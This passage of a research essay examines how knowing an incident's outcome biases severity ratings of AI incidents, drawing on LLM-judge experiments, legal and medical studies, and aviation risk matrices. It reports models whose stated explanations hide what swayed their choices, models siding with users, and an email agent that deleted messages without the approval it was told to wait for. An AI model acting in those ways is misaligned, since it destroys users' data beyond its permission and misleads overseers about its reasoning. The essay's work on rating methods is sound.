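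The model's stored justifications will not reliably reveal these influences. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six older models to choose the better of two texts and attached false labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. On creative writing, swapping the dates changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text by 71 percentage points, yet its explanations never mentioned the dates. On factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations, but swapping them still shifted its choices by 32 points. The Dutch supervisors showed a similar gap between explanation and judgment when they wrote sensible feedback about a trainee's reasoning but marked by the outcome.

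### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The simplest way to keep an incident's outcome from influencing a model's severity rating is to tell the model to ignore it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested similar instructions on Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, telling the models to ignore a person's race and gender or the user's own side in a dispute. They did not test instructions to ignore the outcome of an event.

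The first experiment used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision came in eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, and a ninth that mentioned neither gender nor race. The ninth version shows how a model answers when it hasn't been given that information. People can't unlearn a fact, so researchers can only measure their bias by comparing groups, but they can measure a model's bias on a single case.

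Christian and Mazor compared the log-odds of "yes" with and without the information:

distance from the blinded answer = | log(odds of "yes", informed) − log(odds of "yes", blinded) |

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

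Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and asking the model to imagine not knowing the outcome moved them furthest. A distance of 3.85 means the odds changed by a factof about 47, and 9.24 means a factor of about 10,000. These numbers exaggerate the practical effect when a model is nearly certain, because moving from 99.9% to 99.99999% leaves the answer at "yes". Even so, the model could not reproduce its own blinded judgement.

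On average, the instructions partly reduced the differences between racial and gender groups, and the redacted version in the same conversation left no significant difference. But individual answers were still far from the blinded ones. In one scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men, and when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it favoured women by a larger margin. A tracker that checked only whether harmful and harmless incidents had similar average scores could miss errors like these.

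Both models are now old, and the newer ones Jhang tested overcorrected by only a few points. But in that experiment too, telling a model to set information aside did not restore the answer it would have given without that information.

### Asking a fresh copy

Christian and Mazor's successful method was to send a redacted prompt to a copy of the same model that had no access to the earlier conversation. The copy can use only information from its prompt or its training.

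The models were first given a tool for redacting race and gender themselves. They used it in at most 35% of cases, even when told to ignore race and gender or to imagine not knowing them. Their redactions were also incomplete. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but it left in gendered pronouns in 33% of its calls under one instruction and 18% under the other. For Qwen, the figures were 78% and 65%.

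The researchers then gave each model the answers that a fresh copy of it had produced from correctly redacted prompts. Both models mostly adopted those answers. Their final decisions were closer to the blinded ones than when they had received no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

The method was less effective against the models' tendency to side with the user. In 60 disputes, the models read both sides' accounts, one of them labelled as the user's. Labelling a position as the user's raised GPT-4.1's support for it by 9.3 in log-odds and Qwen's by 16.1. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be biased in the user's favour turned it against the user. The fresh copy saw the two sides only under randomly lettered names, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the copy's verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't, so some bias returned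 at the last step. A severity tool should therefore record the fresh copy's score directly and not let a model that knows the outcome revise it.

The MIT tracker's two calls could be adapted for this purpose. The first would write an account that stops before the ending, and the second would rate potential severity from that account alone. But an ending is harder to remove than a pronoun, because other details can reveal it. If the account mentions that an engineer from another department happened to open the folder, the reader can guess what happened next. The model that writes the account is also given the ending and may choose facts that fit it, as people did when they wrote about the collapsed dam.

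### Asking for several estimates

People can make more accurate estimates by averaging several of their own guesses. Jhang tested a version of this on language models by asking for five weighted estimates in one answer instead of a single number. The results varied by model and task.

One task showed models an irrelevant, randomly generated number and measured how far it pulled their estimates, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Asking for five estimates reduced the pull on Qwen3-8B from 0.95 to 0.34 but increased it on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from 0.04 to 0.20. In the hindsight task, asking Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its higher setting, for five estimates raised the probability it gave to a known outcome by 4.5 points relative to foresight.

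Jhang registered 45 tests in advance, and 11 showed an effect that survived checks for missing data. Only one effect was clearly larger than the threshold Jhang had set for an effect that matters, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b was told that something had happened and then estimated its probability, using five estimates put its answer about 10 points further below 100%.

When a model gives five numbers in one answer, they are not independent, because it generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. Their order may also matter. In a small pilot with four probability problems per condition, asking GPT-4o mini for five estimates raised its average error from 10.9 to 19.3 points, but asking it to give one estimate first and then five lowered the error to 7.3. Developers of a severity tool would need to test the format on their own model and task before relying on it.

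### Incidents the model already knows

Fresh copies of the model worked in Christian and Mazor's experiments because the hidden facts, such as the race of an invented loan applicant, existed only in the prompt. For a famous AI incident, the training data may include news articles, social media posts and the AI Incident Database itself. A fresh copy has the same training as the original, so it may have learned the outcome even if the prompt omits it.

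Removing names from a report often doesn't stop a model from recognising the incident. The report about the Michigan student is still easy to recognise without "Google", "Gemini" and the date, because it describes a chatbot suddenly telling a graduate student to die during a conversation about problems facing older adults. The model's rating may then reflect the headlines, the company's response and the absence of physical injury. Telling the model to forget these details is the kind of instruction that failed above. Jhang also cites 2026 forecasting research by Li and colleagues, which found limits to how well models can simulate ignorance of events from before their training ended.

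Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from early 2025 to limit overlap with the models' training data. A severity tool could similarly use a model whose training ended before the incident, without web search. This is easiest in the first months after an incident, when it is not yet in current models' training data. Later, it requires an older and probably weaker model, and using different models for different incidents makes the scores harder to compare.

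Another approach is to change identifying details, such as the subject of the conversation, but some details affect severity. For example, leaving out the relative who was with the student makes the situation more dangerous.

A tool can also check whether the model recognises a redacted incident by asking another fresh copy to name it or say how it ended. A copy that names the company has clearly recognised the incident, but failure to name it doesn't rule out influence, since models often fail to mention what affected their judgement. A correct guess about the ending is also ambiguous, because the model may have inferred it from clues in the text. Including some invented incidents, which no model can remember, would show how often models can infer the ending from clues alone.

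Recognition could also distort comparisons between incidents. A model is much more likely to recognize a chatbot reply that made headlines worldwide than a halted deletion described in one engineer's blog post. Redaction would then hide the ending of the deletion incident but not the ending or fame of the chatbot reply, so the two scores would be based on different kinds of information.

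## Hiding the outcome and the publicity from raters

Warning raters about outcome bias and hindsight bias would be the easiest way to protect human ratings, but Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* found no discernible effect from warnings. Most experiments support this finding, with a few exceptions. The paper adds that reconstructing how things looked beforehand might help people.

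### Warnings and explanations

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested a judge's warning in a case about a drawbridge. A city could pay $100,000 a year for a winter operator, who would raise the bridge if ice and debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1,000,000. Under a common legal test of negligence, the city should have hired the operator if the cost was less than the probability of a flood times the damage:

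100,000 < p × 1,000,000

The operator was therefore worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Six of 25 Stanford students (24%) chose to hire the operator after hearing the evidence as a planning committee would, before any flood. Another 26 acted as jurors in a lawsuit after a flood and heard almost the same testimony. Fifteen of them (58%) held the city liable. A further 25 jurors also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to think of other ways events could have gone. Fourteen (56%) held the city liable, so the warning made almost no difference.

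Written explanations failed in a similar way among auditors. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) asked 89 auditors to assess a junior colleague who had noticed that revenue in a client's division had grown by 7% while its workforce and floor space had shrunk by about 20%. The colleague ran extra tests and went over budget. On a scale from −5 to 5, the auditors rated the colleague 3.26 on average if the tests uncovered a misstatement and 1.65 if they did not, although the reason for testing was equally good in both cases.

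About half of the auditors also saw a note in the budget file explaining why the extra work was necessary. The gap between the two outcomes was 1.5 points without the note and 1.7 with it. Some auditors misremembered whether they had seen a detailed explanation, but excluding them did not change the conclusion. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, closer consultation between the colleague and the supervisor didn't remove the effect either.

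Other instructions have worked. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, gave 132 people a short case about an injury and asked how likely the defendant's behaviour had been to cause one. The average answer was 56.0%, but it was 41.9% among people who had first read a warning that knowing about an injury makes it seem more likely. Conklin attributes this to timing, because participants in earlier studies received warnings after the facts. However, nobody estimated the risk without knowing about the injury, so 41.9% could be the unbiased answer or an overcorrection. Timing also can't be the whole explanation, because Kamin and Rachlinski's judge gave a first reminder before the testimony, though after describing the flood, and it did not help.

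*Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) reports some success with an instruction tied closely to the task. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, the risk that a man who had killed his mother would reoffend after his release. Psychology students gave an average of 57 if they knew nothing of his later life and 78 if they read that he went on to commit a violent offence. Students who read this but were also told to disregard it, because nobody could have known it at the time, gave an average of 64. Forensic professionals showed no significant bias, with averages of 45, 50 and 45 in the same three conditions. Studies usually find that expertise offers little protection, so this result is an exception, but each group had only 13 to 22 people.

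It is therefore worth giving raters a blunt, specific instruction before they open a file, since this takes almost no effort. The instruction is not enough by itself, because an outcome can change how people remember the rest of a case, and a rater cannot correct for that by ignoring the sentence that reports the outcome. *Blindfolding the Jury* (Diamond, Casper and Ostergren, 1989) describes experiments on lawsuits over illegal police searches. Mock jurors who learned that a search had turned up evidence of a crime remembered ambiguous testimony in ways less favourable to the person searched, and even remembered unfavourable testimony that nobody had given.

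### Split trials

Some courts split a civil trial in two, so that jurors hear about the extent of the harm only if they first find the defendant liable. Matt Groebe tested this arrangement on students with a version of the drawbridge case and reported the results in The Jury Expert, a trade magazine.

| What participants knew | Favoured an operator or held the town liable |
|---|---|
| No flood had happened | 41% |
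| A flood had happened, but not how bad it was | 54% |
| A flood had happened, and its full consequences | 95% |

The difference between 41% and 54% was not statistically significant, but that is not enough to support Groebe's conclusion that splitting the trial essentially eliminated hindsight bias. Detecting a true gap of 13 points with 80% power would take about 230 people per group, and Groebe does not give the sample sizes. The drop from 95% to 54% is much stronger evidence that hiding the extent of the harm makes a difference.

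Estimates of the probability of a flood did not differ significantly among the three groups. Potential severity depends on such probabilities, not on verdicts. Groebe also describes a 1999 study by Hastie and colleagues of a railway accident, in which average estimates did differ, at 34% before the accident and 59% after it. Hiding an outcome may therefore correct judgements of conduct more reliably than estimates of risk.

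In a second experiment, Groebe hid the damage from all participants but influenced what they imagined. Some read about a flood that did little damage and then wrote about the most likely damage in the drawbridge case. Others read about a catastrophic flood in Nashville and wrote about the most severe damage possible. In the first group, 52% found the town liable, compared with 76% in the second, so an imagined outcome can still affect people's judgments when the real one is hidden.

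Diamond and colleagues make the same criticism of hiding facts from juries in general. American courts usually don't tell jurors whether a defendant has insurance, in case it affects the award. But when the researchers asked 192 voters about a road accident, 24% brought up insurance unprompted. If jurors resemble those voters, the chance that at least one of six will think of it is

1 − 0.76⁶ ≈ 81%

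If jurors wrongly assume that the defendant is insured, hiding the lack of insurance can make the award less accurate. Raters of AI incidents could make a similar mistake. They know that databases collect harmful events, so when the outcome is hidden, they may assume that the agent caused severe damage. Blinding therefore doesn't guarantee a correct score. Telling raters that the files include both harmful and harmless outcomes should reduce the problem, though nobody has tested this on incident files.

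Splitting decisions can also fail because of the order in which people make them. *The Impact of Jury Instructions on the Fusion of Liability and Compensatory Damages* (Wissler, Rector and Saks, 2001) examined how a defendant's carelessness affects awards that are meant only to compensate for an injury. Specific instructions reduced this influence, but splitting the decisions did not. One likely reason is that jurors who decide on liability first have already heard about the carelessness when they set the award. Releasing information in stages protects only the judgements that people make before they receive it.

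Hiding the outcome and the publicity may also help raters agree with each other. In *Separating Compensatory and Punitive Damage Award Decisions by Trial Bifurcation* (Adams and Bourgeois, 2006), 59 mock juries decided the same product liability case. Juries that decided on compensation separately from punishment varied less in the compensation they awarded and were less likely to award extremely large sums.

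### Blinded experts and forensic analysts

Expert witnesses may favour whichever side hires them, so some reformers propose that an intermediary hire experts without telling them which side asked. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors a staged malpractice trial. Using a blinded expert doubled a side's odds of a favourable verdict. The study measured how persuasive blinded experts are, but not how accurate they are. An incident database that advertises blind ratings might likewise gain credibility before anyone knows whether its scores have improved.

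Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015), in *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, measured accuracy and found no benefit from blinding. They gave 580 people, recruited through scientific societies, a probability question about a burglary suspect. The correct answer was 50%. Some participants believed they worked for the prosecution, some believed they worked for the defence, and others did not know which side they worked for. Among those who answered without help, the average error was 34.8 percentage points in the prosecution group, 32.6 in the defence group and 33.6 in the blinded group.

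Blinding could remove little bias in this study because the main difficulty was the mathematics. About 88% of people who answered without help got the question wrong, whichever side they were on. Showing people the unanimous answer of a 12-person panel reduced their average error from 33.7 to 27.7 points. Similarly, a rater who doesn't understand what an agent's permissions allow will probably misjudge the danger whether or not they know the outcome.

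Forensic scientists have developed the most detailed procedures for releasing information in stages. *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter on DNA evidence, explains that people tend to interpret data in line with their expectations, especially when the data are ambiguous and people have seen irrelevant information. It proposes that analysts interpret DNA from a crime scene, and write down their conclusions, before they see the suspect's profile. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a broader procedure called Linear Sequential Unmasking. A later version orders the information analysts see by its objectivity, relevance and power to bias. These letters propose procedures but do not report trials of them.

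Doctors who review medical records can do something similar. Arnold (2002), in *Hindsight bias in medicolegal expert reports*, advises expert witnesses to request a patient's complete notes and read them from the beginning, before reading the allegations or what happened after the incident. Arnold bases this advice on experience and gives no data. The closest thing to a test is the Dutch case of abdominal pain, where doctors who saw no outcome judged the care far less harshly than those who saw a bad outcome.

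Showing raters what people could see at the time may help even when the raters already know the outcome. Wu, Shimojo and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, asked people to decide whether blurred photographs contained a human. Evaluators who had seen the sharp versions overestimated how many people would answer correctly, but they overestimated less when the researchers showed them where the original viewers had looked. A rater who knows how an AI incident ended could similarly work through a timeline of what the user saw on screen, although going from photographs to incident files is a large step.

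None of these studies tested whether hiding publicity improves ratings. The case for hiding it is based on evidence that repeated or slanted coverage can change people's judgements.

### Redacting the OpenClaw case

A redactor preparing a blinded account first has to choose a cut-off. For the OpenClaw agent that deleted a researcher's email, a sensible cut-off is the moment it deleted the first message without her approval. The table covers a file on the case line by line. The headline, view count and apology are invented examples of what such files often contain.

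| Line in the file | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Headline: "Rogue agent trashes expert's inbox" | Remove | It reveals harm and sets an alarmed tone |
| Two million people viewed her post | Remove | It measures attention, not danger |
| She worked at Meta and used OpenClaw in February 2026 | Replace with "a user" and "open-source agent software" | Names and dates help raters recognise the event |
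| The agent could delete messages from her account | Keep | Permissions limit how much damage is possible |
| She told it to suggest changes and wait for her approval | Keep | This was a safeguard |
| The instruction had worked on a small test inbox | Keep | She knew this beforehand |
| The software condensed its instructions and lost the order to wait | Keep | It explains why the safeguard failed |
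| The agent began deleting without approval | Keep | This is the action to rate |
| She could not stop it from her phone | Reword | It describes a barrier but hints at the ending |
| She ran to the computer and stopped it | Reword | It reveals the ending but shows that someone was nearby |
| How many messages she lost or recovered | Remove | This is the outcome |
| The agent apologised | Remove | It came after the event and doesn't affect the danger |

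The two lines marked "Reword" are difficult to redact because deleting them would hide how hard the agent was to stop, which affects the chance of a large loss, while keeping them would reveal that she stopped it. A reasonable compromise is to describe her opportunity to intervene without saying whether she succeeded. The phone's failure can stay as a fact about the system, because she could have discovered it earlier with a test.

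The file may also be silent on an important point, such as whether the email service keeps copies of deleted messages. The blinded account should say so openly, because raters may otherwise make different assumptions. The result could read:

> A user gave an open-source software agent access to an email account, including permission to delete messages, and told it to suggest changes and wait for approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. The main inbox was much larger, and the agent condensed its earlier instructions to make room, losing the order to wait. It then began deleting messages without approval. Commands from the user's phone did not stop it. The user was awake and near the computer. It is not known whether the email service kept copies of deleted messages.

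Raters could still guess that the user reached the computer in time. But they would also have to consider what would have happened if the user had been too slow, and the original file gives them no reason to do that.

### Locking the score before revealing the ending

Raters need to know what happened to rate realised severity, so they can work in two stages. They first read the blinded account and submit a score for potential severity, which the software then locks. They then read the ending and score realised severity. Potential severity comes first because a rater who already knows the actual harm can no longer score it blind.

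After a score is locked, the rater should still be able to add a revised score, with a reason, next to the original. The full file might show that a second permission check would have stopped the agent after ten deletions, which the redactor may have missed. Keeping both scores lets anyone using the data see how much the score changed and decide whether the new facts justify the change. Allowing revisions also answers much of Hedden's concern that hiding outcomes deprives raters of evidence, because they receive the evidence later.

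Blinding is harder for famous incidents. Many people who follow AI closely will recognise the OpenClaw case from the redacted account, even without the names. Database maintainers could recruit raters who don't follow AI news, or collect scores within days of an incident, before coverage spreads. After raters lock their scores, maintainers should also ask whether they recognised the event and how they think it ended. Blinding may still fail for the best-known cases, and maintainers should mark those scores as unblinded.

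Redaction also takes time. If one file takes 20 minutes, redacting all 1,460 incidents that Mengesha and colleagues counted in the AI Incident Database would take about 490 hours. A random sample of 150 would take 50 hours and would be enough to find out whether blinding changes the scores before redacting the rest. A language model could write the first drafts, but a person would need to check them, since models have left revealing details in redactions.

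A fixed template limits how much the redactor's knowledge of the outcome can shape the account. The redactor would fill in the same fields for every incident, such as the agent's permissions, its last command, the safeguards in place and the people nearby. Logs, messages and other material from before the cut-off are also safer sources than a journalist's later summary.

Database maintainers can check whether redacted files still reveal the outcome by asking new readers to guess it. If half of the files ended in harm, readers with no useful clues should be right about half the time, and 61 or more correct answers out of 100 independent guesses would be unlikely by chance. Careful readers may still do somewhat better than chance because they should expect fewer losses where safeguards are strong, so a high score is a reason to inspect the redactions but doesn't prove that they are slanted.

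### How a database could measure its own bias

Blinded accounts would also let the people who run an incident database do the experiment that is missing from the research on AI incidents. They would randomly assign each rater to read either the blinded account of an incident or the same account plus the outcome, and ask both groups to rate the incident's potential severity.

The fuller version should add only the ending, because new facts about what stopped the agent could give raters a good reason to change their scores. Both versions should include any facts about barriers that people could have known before the cut-off. Even then, one outcome can justify a small change in the score, so only a larger difference is a sign of bias.

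The analysis should treat incidents that ended in harm separately from those that did not. If knowing about harm raises scores by half a level and knowing that no harm occurred lowers them by the same amount, the average effect across an equal mix is zero, even though every score is biased.

To test publicity as well, the database could use four versions: the blinded account alone, with the ending, with signs of heavy coverage, or with both. This takes no more ratings than testing the ending alone, because each rating counts towards both comparisons. Testing whether publicity changes the effect of the ending takes about four times as many ratings to detect a difference of the same size.

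The number of ratings depends on how large an effect the database wants to detect. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the usual approximation is

ratings per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.39, the average hindsight bias in the 2004 meta-analysis, takes about 103 ratings per version, or 206 in total. The outcome effect among Brazel and colleagues' auditors was much larger, at about d = 0.97 by their published averages and spreads, and would take only about 17 per version. If 30% of raters with the blinded account recognise the incident and score it as though they had read the ending, a true effect of 0.39 shrinks to 0.27, and the number of ratings needed doubles to about 210 per version. Dropping those raters could bias the comparison, because the people who remain may differ from the group that read the ending.

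The formula assumes that all the ratings are independent, as they would be if each came from a different person about a different incident. In practice, a few raters would score many files each. Some people are harsher than others, so ten scores from one rater contain less information than ten scores from ten raters. Suppose that lasting differences between raters account for 20% of the variation in scores, and that each rater scores ten files. If each rater sees only one version, the requirement grows by a factor of

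1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

That brings the requirement to about 290 ratings per version. If each rater instead scores five blinded files and five with the ending, a harsh rater is equally harsh on both sets, so differences in harshness between raters cancel out. The requirement then falls to about 80, if the ending affects all raters to a similar degree. No rater should score both versions of the same incident, because many would remember their first answer and repeat it, as students did in Baron and Hershey's study.

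Using the same incidents repeatedly causes a similar problem. Some incidents are more serious than others, so each should appear equally often in both versions. But endings may also distort the ratings of some incidents more than others, and adding raters can't make up for having too few incidents. Suppose the true effect averages 0.39 but varies between incidents with a standard deviation of 0.3. With four incidents, this variation alone gives a standard error of 0.3/√4 = 0.15. Reaching 80% power requires a total standard error of no more than 0.39/2.8 ≈ 0.14, so no number of raters would be enough. With 50 incidents, the standard error from this variation falls to about 0.04.

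Database maintainers who find no difference should also report how large a bias their test could have missed. With 103 independent ratings per version, the margin of error is about 0.27 standard deviations. A result of zero would rule out an effect as large as the auditors', but not one of 0.2.

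## Structured questions for rating what could have happened

Raters who don't know how an incident ended still have to judge how it could have ended. Structured judgement can help by having them answer fixed questions, with written reasons, instead of giving one overall impression. Hospitals and airlines use such methods. Psychologists have tested a simpler method, in which people describe other ways an event could have turned out.

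### Scoring hospital care in phases

The UK requires hospitals to evaluate their care by reviewing case notes, the records of a patient's stay. In a structured judgement review, a doctor separately scores care at admission, during initial management and during later management, then scores the care overall, and writes comments to justify each score. In *A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2013), 40 doctors reviewed the notes of 1,566 people with chronic lung disease or heart failure at 20 English hospitals and scored their care from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 6 (very best care).

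Scoring each phase of care separately shows where care went wrong. One reviewer gave the first two phases of a patient's care a 4 each. The third got a 2 because staff switched the patient to inhalers too soon and nurses wrongly withheld medication. The overall score of 3 does not show that decline. The scale also works for near misses, because a serious lapse scores 1 if it could have harmed the patient, whether or not it did.

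Only one doctor reviewed each of the 1,566 sets of notes, so that stage of the research could not measure agreement between reviewers. At an earlier stage, two or three physicians independently scored the same notes, and their scores had an intra-class correlation of 0.52. Roughly half the variation in scores therefore came from differences between cases, and the rest from differences between reviewers and from chance.

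Reviewers could see from the notes which patients had died, so outcome bias could have lowered those patients' scores. But they rated care as less than satisfactory for 18% of patients who died and 20% of those who survived, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.08). A standard approximation suggests that poor ratings were probably at most about five percentage points more common after a death. Even that gap would be far smaller than the 40-point drop among the Dutch doctors who read a bad ending to the abdominal pain case.

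That is encouraging, but unlike the Dutch doctors, the English doctors were not judging identical care. If the patients who died were sicker and staff treated them more carefully, outcome bias could have hidden that difference in care. No group reviewed the notes without the structure, so the research also cannot show that structure reduces bias.

The written comments fit the scores, but they are also weaker evidence than they look. Among the patients who died, reviewers made about 21 positive comments for every negative one when they scored care at 6, and about one positive comment for every four negative ones when they scored it at 1. However, the Dutch supervisors also wrote sensible feedback about trainees' reasoning while marking them by the outcome, so comments that fit a score don't show that the outcome had no influence on it.

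*Mortality Case Note Review Use for Hospital Care Quality Improvement* (Te, 2021), a doctoral thesis at the University of Birmingham, examined why reviewers disagree so much about the same notes. Te searched the literature for cognitive biases and used clinical scenarios and an expert panel to consider how they might affect reviewers. Te found that the biases could plausibly influence reviewers but did not measure their effect. In a separate analysis of real reviews, the reviewer attitudes that Te selected had no significant effect on judgements of care, and much of the disagreement remained unexplained.

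A review of an AI agent's mishap could also score each phase separately: the company's decision to grant permissions, the agent's action, and the response. A rater could then score the response high for an engineer's quick rescue and the first phase low for the missing backup. These scores would measure conduct, so rating potential severity would need a different question.

### The aviation matrix

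Airline safety staff have a method for rating potential severity directly. A working group called Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) developed it around 2008. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, describes it in *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024). The rater first supposes that the event had escalated into an accident and chooses the most credible result. The rater then judges how effective the remaining barriers between the event and that accident were. Together, the two answers give a score:

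| Most credible accident | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: aircraft lost or several deaths | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
| Major: one or two deaths, or major damage | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Luck does not count as a barrier, so an aircraft that only luck saved from a catastrophic crash scores 2,500, the same as one that crashed.

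Scores rise steeply so that safety staff can add them up. ICAO's *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a set of training slides, describes the sum as the amount of risk an operator has taken in the past. But how well the sum measures risk depends on the values chosen. One event scored 2,500 counts as much as 25 events scored 100. Airlines may substitute their own values, which could change which of two fleets looks more dangerous.

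The European Union has a more detailed version, the European Risk Classification Scheme, which has applied since January 2021. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) requires assessors to rate the risk of an event "and not its actual outcome". *A New Way to Measure* (Werfelman, 2018) illustrates the difference with an example from the European aviation regulator. A collision between a ground vehicle and a parked aircraft that causes substantial damage is officially an accident, while a near miss between two aircraft in flight is only a "serious incident", although the risk was greater.

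Assessors first choose a severity letter based on the type of accident and how many people could have died. They then consider eight weighted barriers. The last column suggests rough equivalents for an AI agent.

| Aviation barrier | Weight | Possible equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | Permissions that rule out destructive commands |
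| Planning before the flight | 2 | A trial run on copied data |
| Regulations and procedures | 3 | A rule that a person approves each deletion |
| Awareness of danger and action | 2 | A person watching the agent |
| Warning systems | 3 | An automatic alert about mass deletion |
| Late recovery | 1 | Stopping the agent partway through |
| Protections, including "providence" | 1 | Backups, or luck |
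| Low-energy event (some accident types only) | 1 | None |

The assessor identifies the barrier that stopped the event and adds its weight to the weights of any later barriers that would still have worked. Earlier barriers add nothing, because they did not stop the event. A conversion table turns the total, from 0 to 18, into a barrier score from 0 to 9. Each extra point on that score divides the numerical risk by ten.

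Suppose two large airliners are on course to collide and a cockpit warning prompts the pilots to turn away. The assessor gives 3 points for the warning and 1 more on the assumption that a late swerve would still have been possible. The total of 4 gives the event a score of X2, which has a risk value of 10,000 and counts as high risk. If the assessor also makes the doubtful assumption that the "protections" barrier remained, the total rises to 5 and the score becomes X3. That extra point cuts the risk value by 90%, to 1,000, and moves the event into the middle band.

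Assessors must record whether they know or only assume that a barrier held or failed, but the score is calculated the same way in either case. An AI incident database could use the same labels and show them beside the score, so readers can see how much of it rests on assumptions.

The scheme doesn't fully exclude the outcome either. If only "providence" prevents a collision between those airliners, the event is rated X1, a score of 100,000. If they collide, it is rated X0, a score of 1,000,000. The same danger therefore scores a tenth as much when luck prevents the collision, a reduction that the ARMS matrix does not make.

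### How reliable are the aviation methods?

ICAO's guide claims that the ARMS method is less subjective than an ordinary risk matrix because raters no longer have to estimate how likely the original event was. Judging the barriers is still somewhat subjective. The guide recommends using experts for this, but gives no figures on how often they agree.

The closest independent evidence is *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* (Karanikas and Kaspers, 2016), which reports a study at a large European airline. Ten accident investigators judged the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk for 12 real events, and their agreement was low to moderate. In the same work, software that weighted the judgements of 14 experienced pilots identified only four as reliable enough to use as experts. These are small samples from one airline, but the investigators were answering much the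 same question as ARMS raters do. They also know the barriers in their field well, so raters of AI incidents will probably agree less.

According to ICAO, the working group did not design the method for other industries and no longer meets, and nobody has reviewed the method since 2010. Anyone who adapts it to another field needs a new list of barriers. Aviation's weights would be a poor starting point for AI agents because "protections" earn only 1 of 18 points. That may be because little can soften a mid-air collision, but when an agent deletes data, a complete backup can undo almost all the harm.

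### Imagining other endings

A rater who chooses the most credible accident imagines a different outcome, and psychologists have studied whether this reduces hindsight bias. *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) found that the bias shrank but did not disappear when people considered how a scientific study could have come out differently. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988) gave neuropsychologists a case with three possible diagnoses, and those who wrote down a reason for each diagnosis showed less hindsight bias. In *Learning to Consider Alternative Causes*, Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues note that several researchers have neutralised the bias with prompts of this kind.

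Asking people for too many alternative outcomes can increase hindsight bias. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people to list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias. Those who listed ten found it hard and showed more bias than usual, presumably because they took the difficulty as a sign that few other outcomes were possible.

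Two further papers support that explanation. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, Sanna and Schwarz (2003) had people list 4 or 12 ways that a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have gone differently. Listing 12 increased the bias, but the trend reversed when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, some people thought about alternatives while contracting their brow muscles, as if concentrating hard. They rated the known outcome as more likely than people who did not frown. Frowning adds no arguments, so a feeling of effort seems to be enough to raise the bias.

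For AI incidents, this suggests asking raters for only one or two other ways the incident could have ended. A safety team that tries to list a dozen ways a halted deletion could have gone wrong may struggle after the fourth and take the difficulty as a sign that the agent was never very dangerous. A form could also tell raters that thinking of other endings is hard because news reports omit technical details, which might stop them from drawing that conclusion. Nobody has tested either idea on incident files.

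Raters should write down the other ways an incident could have ended. In Kamin and Rachlinski's study, the judge's request that jurors imagine other endings had little effect, possibly because the jurors ignored it. On a written form, an empty box shows that a rater has skipped this step.

Even then, the prompt may reduce only hindsight bias and leave outcome bias untouched.

### Scoring the OpenClaw and Gemini cases

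We can try the ARMS matrix on the OpenClaw agent that deleted a researcher's email and the Gemini message that told a student to die. Its row labels fit these incidents only loosely because they describe aircraft accidents.

For OpenClaw, the event to score is the first deletion without approval. The agent was working through her email, so the most credible accident is the loss of much of her inbox, which is closest to "minor damage". Her order to wait and her commands from the phone had both failed, so they don't count as remaining barriers. The only barrier left was a person who might notice and reach the computer in time. That barrier is weak, so the column is "minimal" and the score is 20.

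That score assumes that the email service kept no copies. If the service could restore every deleted message, the barriers were effective and the score falls to 2. If there were no copies and she was near the computer only by luck, no barrier remained and the score rises to 100. The highest score is 50 times the lowest, although the agent's behaviour is the same in all three cases.

The Gemini case is harder to score. ARMS raters score the risk of the event itself and leave out the risk of similar events, so they would consider only this student, not every Gemini user. The most credible escalation is distress that needs treatment, which fits "minor injuries". Gemini's own safeguards had failed by the time the message appeared. The remaining barriers were a relative in the room and the student's ability to recognise the reply as a malfunction. A rater who judges these barriers "limited" would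 score the event 4. A rater who thinks that only the relative's presence prevented a worse reaction, and that the relative was there by luck, would choose "not effective" and score it 100.

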